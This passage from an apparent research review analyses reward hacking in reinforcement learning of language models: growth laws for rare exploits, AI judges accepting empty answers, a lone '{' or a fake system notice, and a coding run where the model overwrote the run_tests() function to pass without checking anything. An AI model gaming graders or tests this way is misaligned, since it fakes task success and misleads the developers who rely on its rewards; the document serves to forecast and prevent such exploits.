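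The theorem covers the worst case in a simplified model that learns only the weights on a fixed set of features. Poor coverage makes discovery slow, but good coverage doesn't guarantee that training will amplify an exploit.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) shows, again for a simplified model, that if the starting model gives the rewarded response with probability α, a form of policy gradient can make that response nearly certain, using a number of graded outputs that grows as 1/α. When α is no better than chance, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. Scoring each token, rather than only the finished response, avoids this exponential growth. So a long exploit that is rewarded only at the end is much harder to discover than one that earns partial credit along the way, and a developer whose environment rewards intermediate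 progress has more reason to worry about long exploits.

### Two growth laws for a rare exploit

How much a low starting rate protects a run depends on how an exploit's growth varies with how often the model produces it. Let p be the exploit's share of the outputs on a prompt, and let A be the average advantage of the exploit's outputs.

Suppose first that the exploit has its own *logit*. A logit is a score that the model turns into a probability by exponentiating it and dividing by the total over all the options. By the update rule in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025), drawing the exploit once raises its logit by η(1 − p)A, where η is the learning rate. For a rare exploit this is about ηA. Then:

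1. The trainer draws the exploit with probability p, so its logit rises by about ηAp per output on average.
2. A small rise in the logit raises the probability by the same fraction of itself, so p grows by p × ηAp, or ηAp².

The rate comes in twice, because a rare exploit is seldom drawn and because each draw adds only a percentage of a small number. Rad and colleagues derive the same square for GRPO. If A stays constant, the time to grow from p₀ to p₁ is

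(1/p₀ − 1/p₁) / (ηA)

which for a small p₀ is roughly proportional to 1/p₀.

Now suppose instead that the exploit's log-probability rises at a steady rate s, however rare the exploit is. Growth is then exponential, and the time from p₀ to p₁ is

log(p₁/p₀) / s

This is how the *replicator equation* from evolutionary biology behaves, in which a type's share grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the population's average fitness. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that the natural policy gradient, a variant of policy gradient, follows this equation when every option has its own logit. The natural gradient corrects for how a softmax shrinks the effect of updates on rare options. Rad and colleagues get the same equation for GRPO if each update has a KL penalty for moving away from the *current* policy rather than from a fixed reference copy.

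The table shows how long an exploit takes to reach 10% of outputs. The two columns use different units, so times can be compared only within a column.

| Starting rate | Own logit, in units of 1/(ηA) | Steady log growth, in units of 1/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 990 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 9,990 | 6.9 |

If an exploit that starts at 1% takes 100 training steps to reach 10%, an otherwise identical one that starts at 0.01% takes about 11,100 steps under the square law and 300 under steady log growth. Most runs in this literature are shorter than 11,100 steps, but 300 is an ordinary length. If an audit rules out starting rates above 0.1%, the exploit would take at least about 11 times as long to reach 10% as one that starts at 1% under the square law, but could take only twice as long under log growth.

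The amount of warning also differs between the laws. Under the square law, an exploit that starts at 1% spends more than half of its time getting to 2%, and then grows rapidly. Under log growth, that first doubling takes about 30% of the time.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation slightly complicates the square law. If only the exploit earns a reward and the groups are very large, a rarer exploit gets a larger advantage. Growth is then proportional to p to the power 1.5, and the exploit at 0.01% takes about 14 times as long as the one at 1%, rather than 111 times. But with groups of 8 or 16, when an exploit at either rate appears, it is usually the only one in its group. Its advantage then hardly depends on its rate, so the square law describes the early phase better.

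A real network uses the same weights for every output, rather than a separate logit for each exploit, so reinforcement on one prompt changes behaviour on others. This can move the growth towards either law. Suppose an exploit is common on a few prompts and very rare on the rest. Learning on the few also raises its log-probability on the rest, at a speed set by how common it is on the few. On the prompts where the exploit is rare, this looks like steady log growth. If the exploit is equally rare on every prompt, the shared weights pool the evidence from all of them. Growth is then faster than if each prompt were learned separately, but it still follows the square law.

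*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows how far this transfer can go. The researchers fine-tuned a small Gemma model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused questions labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then ran reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers regardless of which character gave them. The model became Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero because Alice refuses them. Since the researchers deliberately trained the two characters into the model, the experiment shows that this kind of transfer can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

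Transfer can also come from related behaviour. If honest solutions often involve opening the test file, training makes opening it more common, and editing it may also become more common, even before any edit has earned a reward. Training on other tasks does less to increase an exploit that has to be worked out anew for each task, such as hard-coding the expected outputs of a particular test suite, so that exploit should behave more as though it had its own logit.

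The little direct evidence on timing leans towards the square law, since Lyu and colleagues found that time to onset was roughly proportional to one over exposure. Which law applies also determines how well counts can rank exploits. Under the square law, an exploit ten times rarer than another needs an advantage about 11 times as large to reach 10% at the same time. Under log growth, it needs a growth rate only twice as high, so a moderately better reward can outweigh a tenfold difference in counts.

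### When honest solutions stop an exploit

Both growth laws assume that the exploit's advantage is positive and stays constant. Neither has to be true. Suppose the grader accepts a wrong pattern with probability f, its false-positive rate, and accepts the policy's outputs on the same prompts with average probability q. With rewards of 0 and 1, and groups large enough for their averages to be reliable, the pattern's average advantage is

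(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

The overall probability of the pattern, including attempts that the grader rejects, rises only while f is greater than q. Each accepted attempt still gets a positive advantage when f is below q, but the rejected attempts lower the pattern's probability more than the accepted ones raise it.

A pattern with a false-positive rate of 30% has an average advantage of 0.25 while the grader accepts 20% of all outputs (q = 20%), so training makes it more common. If the policy gets better at the task and q rises to 30%, the average advantage falls to zero. At 50% it is −0.4, and training suppresses the pattern. An exploit therefore has to spread before honest learning raises q too far. Lyu and colleagues saw a case close to this threshold, where a pattern that seemed likely to dominate, judged by exposure, never became common. The judge accepted it 30% of the time, against 26%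 for the starting policy's outputs overall.

An exploit that always works, such as a successfully rewritten test, never scores below the average, though its advantage shrinks to zero as the average approaches 100%. How common the exploit becomes depends on what else was passing at the start.

Suppose the honest solve rate on a prompt is 20%, the exploit rate is 1%, and both kinds of output always pass. Under steady log growth, the two grow in proportion and replace the failures, until the policy's outputs are about 95% honest solutions and 5% exploits. The exploit rate therefore stops growing after rising almost fivefold. Under the square law, honest solutions end with an even larger share, because the more common of two equally rewarded behaviours gets more reinforcement per unit of probability. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that in this case the ratio between the two keeps moving in favour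 of whichever was ahead. If the honest solve rate is 0.1% instead of 20%, the exploit ends at about 91% under log growth and higher under the square law.

This may partly explain why six of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained got better at the puzzle even though they could have rewritten the test. Some of those models may also have hardly ever tried the exploit.

Rad and colleagues simplify the condition by treating all wrong outputs alike. The average acceptance rate lies between the rates for correct and wrong outputs, so wrong outputs are accepted more often than average only if the grader accepts them more often than correct ones. In their model, training with any better-than-chance grader eventually eliminates wrong outputs, only more slowly if the grader is poor. They tested this prediction by deliberately adding grading errors while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen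 model to write Python. Accuracy rose as long as the grader accepted correct programs more often than wrong ones, and fell when the reverse was true.

This is reassuring about random grading errors, but exploits aren't random errors. Imagine 1,000 outputs:

| Kind of output | Number | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 200 | 180 (90%) |
| Ordinary mistakes | 780 | 16 (2%) |
| One exploitable pattern | 20 | 19 (95%) |

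The grader accepts outputs with the exploitable pattern at a higher rate than correct solutions, even though it looks excellent overall, accepting only 35 of the 800 wrong outputs, or about 4%. Under the idealised dynamics of Barzdukas and colleagues, training eventually ends with whatever has the highest average reward, which here is the exploit. This could take far longer than any real run, because correct solutions begin ten times as common and receive almost as much reward on average.

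*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found a partly similar pattern in training on test suites whose flaws were not planted deliberately. The overall share of wrong-but-accepted programs fell in one of the three families it tested and stayed flat in the other two. But close to half of the reward given to wrong programs went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated on particular tasks that one could have identified in advance without running anything. To predict whether an exploit will become more common, a developer should therefore compare f with q for each pattern, on the prompts where it occurs, rather than rely on the grader's overall error rate.

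## Predicting which flaw in an AI judge is exploited first

An AI judge that compares answers with a key can have a dozen flaws, and a policy trained against it tends to end up exploiting one of them. Lyu and colleagues tested whether a developer can predict which one before training, based on how often the starting policy produces the pattern that exploits each flaw and how often the judge accepts it. This is the most direct test of exposure as a forecast, but it is artificial because the researchers had to plant the patterns in the policy before training would amplify any of them.

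### Judges that accept empty answers

Researchers found some of these flaws by accident. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the policy's answers. During training, the answers shrank to under 30 tokens, consisting of phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and the judge kept marking them correct.

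The researchers then submitted ten such responses, including a blank space and a lone colon, to several judges on five sets of reasoning questions. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. A larger judge wasn't always safer, since Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 12.6%. On school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 87.6% to zero when the prompt left out the question and included only the response and the reference answer.

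A high acceptance rate doesn't mean a policy will find the flaw. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, using an AI judge to give a second opinion on answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. One run used a small DeepSeek model as the judge, and another used the same model after fine-tuning for judging, which had made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. About 450 steps into training against the fine-tuned judge, the reward rose sharply while the true quality of the answers fell, because the policy had learned to answer with a lone "{" or a long string of gibberish. This didn't happen in the run with the original judge.

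Yet the original judge was also easy to fool. Huang and colleagues submitted 13 kinds of fake answer to 471 problems. The original judge accepted 23.6% of the answers made of empty symbols, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned judge, and it accepted gibberish about twice as often as the fine-tuned judge did. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the original judge. Lyu and colleagues start instead from the possibility that the policy rarely produced the particular strings the judge would have accepted, which testing the judge alone can't reveal.

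### Planting the patterns

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with integer answers. Each run lasted 300 GRPO steps, and each step sampled eight outputs for each of 32 prompts. They tracked 14 families of patterns, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. The families include the lone "{", the bare word "True", random characters, a fake system notice that tells the judge to say yes, and "Thought process:". Each of seven AI judges served in turn as the only source of reward. Rule-based detectors and an answer checker monitored the outputs but had no effect on training.

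The researchers also sorted the problems by difficulty. The starting model had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts, and each easy problem five to seven times.

The unmodified model produces one of these patterns about once in 9,200 outputs, so even a judge that accepted every instance would have given a total exposure of only 0.03 rewarded exploits per step. The researchers therefore raised the propensities by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by pattern strings.

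If they had planted the judges' favourite strings most heavily, they could not have separated the effect of propensity from the effect of the false-positive rate. They avoided this with a Latin square, a design in which every group receives every treatment once. They split the 14 families at random into three groups and made three starting policies:

| Starting policy | Each pattern in group A | Each pattern in group B | Each pattern in group C |
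|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

The percentages are shares of the fine-tuning examples. Across the three policies, a pattern's planted share varies 13-fold, while a given judge's FPR for it stays the same. FPR alone therefore cannot explain why different patterns won in one set of three runs against the same judge, where the pattern with the highest FPR won only once.

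The 36 main runs included 24 "core" runs, one for each combination of four judges, two difficulty levels and three starting policies. Another nine runs used three other judges on hard problems, and three control runs started from a policy fine-tuned without planted patterns.

Every ten steps, the policy answered each of 100 evaluation problems twice. A pattern's onset is the first of two consecutive checks in which its share of wrong but accepted outputs was at least five percentage points above its starting level. The run's winner is the pattern with the earliest onset.

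### The winning pattern had the highest exposure

At least one pattern took off in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the winning pattern was the one with the highest exposure. In five of those runs, it had neither the highest FPR nor the highest propensity.

| Score | Winners ranked first, out of 12 | AUROC on the core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| FPR alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 0.847 |

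The last column is the probability that a randomly chosen pattern that took off has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Using the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers as the score gave 0.379, which is worse than guessing.

On this measure, exposure has only a small lead over FPR. Nine of the 336 combinations of run and pattern in the core runs took off, which gives 2,943 pairs of one that took off and one that did not. Ranking by FPR gets about 185 of these pairs wrong, and ranking by exposure about 77. FPR does well because it is enough to rule out the many patterns that the judge hardly ever accepts. With the three further judges, the lead shrinks to 0.017, and its 95% interval extends down to zero. Naming the winner is harder because it means choosing among the patterns that a judge does accept, and FPR alone failed at this half the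 time.

The results also help explain what Huang and colleagues saw. Lyu and colleagues tested the same two judges on single strings rather than on averages over a family, and the judges turned out to differ much more. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the original on 13%. For "Thought process:" the figures were 61% and 37%. On hard problems, the three starting policies all learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge, but only one learned to exploit the original. (Fine-tuning may not account for the whole difference. Only the fine-tuned judge saw the question in its prompt, which Zhao and colleagues found can make a judge easier to fool.)

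No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited in the main runs. At least one pattern reached that level in 13 of the 21 hard-problem runs with planted patterns. Exploitation followed in 12 of those 13 runs and in none of the other eight. The researchers chose the threshold using the main runs, so the nine runs with three further judges are a fairer test. The threshold correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of them.

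A developer shouldn't reuse the number 1.92 for another training run, because it applies to a 300-step run with 256 rollouts per step. In a longer run, patterns with less exposure have more time to grow. In a larger batch, the same exploit rate gives a higher exposure, but each output counts for less if the trainer averages the update over the batch. Neither problem affects the ranking of patterns within one run.

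The 12 winners also do not show that a simple product is exactly the right formula. Exposure gives the logarithms of propensity and FPR equal weight, but any score that weights log propensity between 0.46 and 1.66 times as heavily as log FPR also ranks all 12 winners first. The planted shares were so far apart that using each pattern's share of the fine-tuning data in place of its measured propensity still ranks every winner first, so the researchers could have skipped the sampling. The main runs therefore give little evidence on whether sampling can separate patterns that a policy produces at similar rates.

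### Forecasts recorded before training

In the main runs, pattern strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data. For a less extreme test, Lyu and colleagues built six new starting policies, each with two planted patterns that together made up 3 to 3.8% of the examples. In each pair, the policy produced one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more often. Before training, the researchers recorded which pattern they predicted would win and when its exploitation would begin.

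One of these policies made the claim about "advanced algorithms" described earlier, with an exposure of 0.0213 × 0.61 × 256, or 3.33. The other planted pattern was a claim that theorems prove the answer correct. The judge accepted it on 90% of problems, compared with 61% for the algorithms claim, but the policy produced it only 0.59% of the time, so its exposure was 1.35. The theorems claim therefore ranks first by FPR but second by exposure.

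To predict the onset, the researchers fitted a line to the 12 first onsets of the main runs:

log t = 5.64 − 1.03 log x

Here t is the training step, x is the exposure, and the logarithms are natural. For x = 3.33, log x is 1.20, so log t is 4.40 and t is about 82. The spread of the main runs around the line gives a 90% window from step 44 to step 153. In the actual run, the claim about algorithms took off first, at step 60.

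The slope of −1.03 means that doubling the exposure roughly halves the time to onset. This would be expected if a pattern takes off after a roughly fixed number of rewarded exploits.

| Predicted winner (exposure) | Other planted pattern (exposure) | Ranking that favours the other pattern | Predicted onset (90% window) | Actual onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced algorithms (3.33) | Theorems (1.35) | FPR | 82 (44–153) | 60 |
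| Advanced algorithms (3.37) | Theorems (0.89) | FPR | 81 (43–151) | 50 |
| Lone "{" (4.33) | "Thought process:" (1.46) | FPR | 62 (33–117) | 40 |
| Lone "{" (4.55) | "Thought process:" (1.24) | FPR | 59 (32–111) | 40 |
| Theorems (3.23) | Fake system notice (1.43) | Propensity | 84 (45–158) | 60 |
| Theorems (3.66) | Fake system notice (1.55) | Propensity | 74 (40–139) | 50 |

In all six runs, the policy exploited the predicted pattern first, and exploitation began within the predicted window. None of these cases was close, however. The researchers trained a policy only if the predicted pattern's exposure was at least 1.3 times the runner-up's, and in all six runs it was more than double. They abandoned an earlier pairing because their samples couldn't reliably show that exposure and propensity favoured different patterns.

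The windows are wide, and all six onsets came early, at 62 to 73% of the predicted step. Rewards for the winning patterns had come at 2.1 to 3.4 times their starting rate, compared with 1.2 to 2.6 times in the main runs, perhaps because fewer other patterns were competing. Since real fine-tuning data is more likely to resemble the lightly planted policies, a developer who relied on the fitted line could overestimate the time left before onset. The line is also unreliable at low exposures, because it comes only from runs in which a pattern took off within 300 steps. It predicts onset at step 281 for an exposure of 1, but no main-run pattern with an exposure that low took off.

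### Removing one flaw

A developer who knows the most likely exploit will want to block it. Lyu and colleagues simulated this by repeating four of the core runs on hard problems, adding a rule that rejected one pattern. They again recorded their predictions before the runs.

In two of the runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false positive rate, and the winner was the same as before. In the other two, they blocked the previous winner, and the model began exploiting a different pattern only 10 steps after the original onset in one run and 20 in the other.

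Exposure predicted three of the four winners. It failed in the near-threshold case described earlier, where the fake system notice had the highest exposure but the third-ranked pattern won. FPR alone predicted none of the four, but the researchers had picked runs in which the two rankings disagreed, so FPR could be right only where exposure was wrong. Also, in two of exposure's three successes, the winner was the same one that the judge and starting policy had already produced without the block.

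### Why patterns took off only on hard problems

In twelve pairs of core runs, the two runs differed only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs, a pattern took off on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. In the other five, no pattern took off on either. Some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4 on the easy problems, for which the fitted line predicts onset at around step 28, yet they stayed flat for all 300 steps.

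Exposure leaves out how the rest of the group is doing. In the first ten steps, the judges that were open to exploitation accepted 19 to 23% of all outputs on hard problems and 61 to 67% on easy ones. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q of the outputs, each accepted output gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The 7 and the 8 appear because the trainer used the sample standard deviation. The advantage is about 1.9 when q is 20% and 0.7 when q is 64%, so an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much reinforcement on a hard problem as on an easy one.

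Lyu and colleagues also propose a second score, which multiplies a pattern's propensity by its average advantage at the start of training, counting rejected exploits as well as accepted ones:

expected-advantage score = propensity × (FPR − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

Here q₀ is the share of the starting policy's outputs that the judge accepts. A pattern with a propensity of 2% and an FPR of 60% has an exposure of 3.1 however hard the problems are, but its expected-advantage score depends on q₀. On hard problems, with q₀ at 20%, the score is 0.02 × 0.4/0.4, or 0.02. On easy problems, with q₀ at 64%, it is 0.02 × (−0.04)/0.48, or about −0.002, so training would at first make the pattern slightly less common.

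The second score ranks all 12 main-run winners first, as well as all six in the runs with two planted patterns. Its AUROC on the core runs is 0.993, against 0.974 for exposure. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the easy problems; on the hard ones alone, the second score reaches 0.988, against 0.984 for exposure. The researchers treat this as a secondary analysis, but there is little reason not to compute the score, since it has no fitted parameters and its only extra input is how often the judge accepts outputs the developer has already sampled.

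The hard and easy problems came from two datasets in different proportions, so they differ in more than difficulty. The gap in acceptance rates also appears within a single dataset, but the researchers did not train on one dataset alone.

A different kind of experiment supports the same formula. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, altered an accurate checker for decimal arithmetic to accept any answer that contained a chosen word. How often the checker wrongly accepted answers at the start didn't explain the outcome of training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of grading errors, summarises the result as a product much like the expected-advantage score. The loss of accuracy followed the advantage of outputs containing the word, multiplied by how often the starting policy used it. When the word worked only half the time, the policy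 didn't learn to exploit it.

The same experiment shows that predicting an exploit is different from predicting how much it will reduce accuracy. When the checker rewarded "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with the accurate checker. When the checker rewarded "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A model can open with "Certainly!" and still do the sum, but the model that learned to write Python-like code made up the code's output.

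### Later takeovers

The first pattern to take off isn't always dominant at the end. In three of the four runs where the runner-up had the higher FPR, the runner-up took off 10, 20 and 130 steps after the winner and had replaced it by step 300. These three runner-ups had starting exposures between 0.89 and 1.46, lower than those of any pattern that took off in the main runs.

The average advantage explains how this can happen. One judge accepted "{" 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time. At the start it accepted about 22% of all outputs, so both patterns were well above average, and "{" collected rewards faster because the policy produced it more often. Suppose "{" then spreads until it fills almost every group. The judge now accepts about 69% of outputs, and the average advantage of "{" is close to zero. For "Thought process:" it is

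(0.86 − 0.69) / √(0.69 × 0.31) ≈ 0.37

and the pattern grows, as long as the policy still produces it. In the fourth run the policy had stopped producing the runner-up, and the first winner stayed in place.

Across all the experiments, a second pattern became much more frequent in six runs, and each time it had a higher FPR than the first. To guess which pattern a long run will end up exploiting, a developer should therefore also look at the patterns with the highest FPR among those the policy produces, even if their exposure is low.

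### From planted patterns to natural ones

The 12 main-run winners aren't 12 independent successes, because they come from only three starting policies. Adding the six starting policies with two planted patterns makes nine. Exposure predicted the winner correctly for all nine, propensity alone for four, and FPR alone for two. This is fairly strong evidence against relying on FPR alone (p = 0.016) and weaker evidence against relying on propensity alone (p = 0.063). Patterns took off more often at higher planted shares. Of the 112 combinations of core run and pattern at each share, none took off at 0.3%, two at 1.2%, and seven at 4.0%. That trend narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and all nine takeoffs came from only four of the 14 families.

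It is also unclear how much of this applies to policies that nobody has tampered with. At the 1.5-billion-parameter model's natural rates, every pattern's exposure was far below the level at which any pattern spread, and the control runs accordingly showed no exploitation. Yet the policies of Zhao and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues found such strings without any planting. Gupta and Joshi report that five of ten repeated runs against a yes-or-no judge collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that became fixed within about 170 steps. Nobody had measured the propensities beforehand, so these cases don't show whether exposure would have predicted which pattern was exploited. Only half of Gupta and Joshi's runs collapsed, which suggests that chance matters a good deal when an exploit starts out rare. A developer might therefore be able to forecast how likely exploitation is, but not when it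 will happen.

A ranking also covers only the patterns on the developer's list. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to answer questions with GPT-4o as the judge. Around step 400, its judged accuracy on a separate set of questions jumped from about 5% to about 95%, but only 6.7% of the answers marked correct contained the reference answer. The model had learned to use headers, bullet points and bold text in a style that the judge rewarded. Three other models trained in the same project showed nothing unusual.

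That style is not among the 14 families, and newer judges may also resist the known strings. Lyu and colleagues considered Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, as another judge but left it out because it accepted "Thought process:" on only 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4% and none of the other strings. A developer using that judge would calculate exposures close to zero for the whole list and still wouldn't know whether it would accept wrong answers because of their formatting.

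## How initial rates compared with later hacking in four other experiments

Lyu and colleagues measured their starting policies carefully, but they had to plant the patterns they measured. Four other experiments, dating from December 2025 to June 2026, also make it possible to compare a model's behaviour at or near the start of training with its behaviour later in reinforcement learning. They involve secretly rewarded words, a loophole in a coding environment, judges with a known bias, and the Countdown-Code arithmetic puzzle. None used a model with more than eight billion parameters, and only the first two give a numerical starting rate.

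### Secretly rewarded words

In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted reinforcement learning, asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for stories about an ancient forest and secretly gave extra reward to any story that contained a chosen word. Each run rewarded a different word and lasted 100 steps of 128 outputs. Using the word is about the simplest exploit possible, though it isn't quite an exploit in the sense used so far, because a story with the word can still be good. The word does, however, earn reward that has nothing to do with the task. Since software checks for the word, the false-positive rate is 100%, and exposure is the word's baseline rate times 128.

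| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Rewarded stories per step at the start | Steps until half of stories contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |

Without exception, the more common a word was at the start, the sooner it reached half of all stories. Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe, and that rare hacks just take longer to spread.

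The baselines are less precise than they look. All six are multiples of 1/640 after rounding, which suggests that the company sampled 640 stories and saw "Tuesday" in one of them, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. The 95% intervals for the true rates are about 0.004% to 0.87% for "Tuesday", 0.04% to 1.1% for "copper" and 0.1% to 1.4% for "ocean", so the true order of the three words is uncertain. The true rate of "Tuesday" could also be several times lower than that of "copper", which would help explain why "Tuesday" took more than twice as long.

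The experiment also didn't test any word much rarer than "Tuesday". A run of 100 steps contains 12,800 stories. If the model used a word once in 100,000 stories and that rate didn't change, there would be an 88% chance that the word never appeared during the run, and training would have nothing to reinforce. It may still be true that rare hacks only take longer to emerge, but they could take longer than anyone trains. The table does support the narrower but still useful claim that a word seen one to three times in 640 samples can spread to half the outputs in about 100 steps.

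It also allows a rough check of the two growth laws described earlier, the square law and steady log growth. Each law predicts how much longer a rarer word should take to reach 50%:

| Comparison | Times rarer | Steady log growth | Square law | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight against forgotten | 5 | 1.9 times as long | 5.7 times | 1.6 times |
| Copper against midnight | 5 | 1.5 times | 5.1 times | 2.5 times |
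| Tuesday against copper | 2 | 1.1 times | 2.0 times | at least 2.2 times |

Common words grew about as fast as log growth predicts, while the rarest word was as slow as the square law predicts, or slower. Prime Intellect instead says the relationship flattens below 1% because an early search phase takes up most of the time there. That fits "copper" and "ocean", which differ by one occurrence and one step, but not the gap of more than 55 steps between "copper" and "Tuesday". Only one time is listed per word, so neither interpretation is certain.

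"Tuesday" may also have been slow to become common because more of the story had to change to accommodate it. A copper key fits easily into a forest story, and rewarding "copper" hardly changed the model's other vocabulary. Rewarding "Tuesday" shifted nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points, "seven" by 12 and "river" by 10, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. The model had moved from fairy tales to a more specific kind of adventure story, in which a day of the week makes sense. A baseline rate doesn't measure how much of the surrounding output has to change before an exploit can become common.

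### Task difficulty when the exploit is a bonus

In a second set of runs, Prime Intellect held the rewarded word fixed at "silver" and changed the task. The model had to write a short text under constraints, such as using exactly five sentences and no commas, and software scored how well it met them. The training reward was

(1 − w) × task score + w × (1 if the text contains "silver", otherwise 0)

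for some weight w. The company varied how many constraints counted and how the task score combined them.

| How the task was scored | Task score during training | Steps until half of texts contain "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All constraints, no credit unless every one is met | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Easiest constraint only | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Full credit for meeting any one constraint | 1 from the start | 51 |
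| All constraints, averaged | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Seven constraints, averaged | rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The word spread fastest where the task score couldn't change, either because the task was too hard for the model or because the model had already mastered it. Prime Intellect's explanation is that each rollout carries very little information about what to change, and when the task score varies, it uses up most of that information, leaving little about the word.

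Division by the group's standard deviation, as in GRPO, would produce the same effect. If one text in a group of eight contains "silver" and all eight have the same task score, that text gets an advantage of 2.6 no matter how small w is. If the task scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 and w is 0.1, the word adds only about 0.5 to the advantage on average, because the variation in task scores makes up most of the denominator. A tiny accidental bonus is therefore most dangerous on prompts where the rest of the reward is constant.

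This seems to contradict the judge study, where patterns spread only on hard problems, but the two exploits are rewarded differently. A judge that accepts "{" gives it the same reward of 1 as an honest answer, so the policy gains little by using it on an easy problem. "Silver" adds reward on top of a perfect task score. An easy task therefore protects against exploits that replace solving it, but not against exploits that add to the reward for solving it.

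Some of these gaps may be noise. In a separate comparison of system prompts, "silver" took 64 steps to take off with no system message. If that setting was otherwise the same as the averaged one in the table, which took 58, then differences of about six steps mean little. In the same comparison, telling the model "do not write about metals or metallic colors" moved takeoff from step 64 to step 41, and from step 66 to step 53 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Prime Intellect suggests that naming metals makes related words, including "silver", more likely, and that small models don't handle the "not" reliably. If so, the instruction raised the initial rate. The prompt's effect on takeoff is another reason to audit with the training run's own prompts.

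### An overwritten test function

The second experiment, from December 2025, had a more realistic loophole. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles. The prompt included the fact that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but not that the model could replace this function. The environment defined run_tests() before running the model's code, so if that code defined a function with the same name, the model's version replaced the original. The model could therefore get the full reward by writing a run_tests() that checked nothing.

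Before training, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of outputs, about one in 1,100. Training used GRPO for 200 steps, with 256 rollouts per step in groups of 16. The researchers counted a run as hacked once exploits outnumbered correct solutions in a training step, which happened after about 80 to 100 steps in every run they observed. After training, the model exploited the loophole in about 79% of evaluation outputs. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but still wrote its own test function. Together, these exploits and attempts made up about 93% of outputs, roughly 1,000 times the initial rate. A model trained on the same problems without the loophole stayed at around 0%.

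Exploit attempts at a rate of 0.09% are easy to overlook when auditing a starting policy. A sample of 1,000 outputs has about a 40% chance of containing none. With 4,000 outputs that chance falls to about 3%, but the developer would still expect only three or four attempts, which would be easy to dismiss. The 0.09% also includes failed attempts, so the rate of rewarded exploits was even lower. Exploits still became more common than correct solutions within 100 training steps.

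The attempts that accompany correct solutions probably matter here. A correct program earns the reward whether or not the model also replaced the test function, so training can reinforce the habit of writing a test function even without a real exploit. In one countermeasure, the researchers used the true tests to identify every real exploit and removed those outputs from the weight updates. Attempts still became more common, and the trained models' exploit rate gradually rose to 0.9%, which supports the idea that correct solutions were still reinforcing the habit. A count of the starting policy's exploits should therefore include harmless versions of the same action, since they can turn into exploits later.

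### Known biases added to a judge

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers train models on them by having an AI judge score each output against a rubric, a list of criteria. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a testbed, CHERRL, to study what happens when such a judge is biased. They used two judges, both running on Qwen3.5-27B. One scored the output against the rubric, and the other checked only for a chosen feature and added 0.5 to the reward if the feature was present. They used the rubric score alone to measure true quality.

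The four biases favoured particular words, a friendly or reassuring tone, self-praise, and a rigid format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings. On HealthBench, for example, it began ending its answers with an invitation to "feel free" to ask more. Its HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 when it trained without an added bias, but fell to 36.1 when the judge rewarded self-praise.

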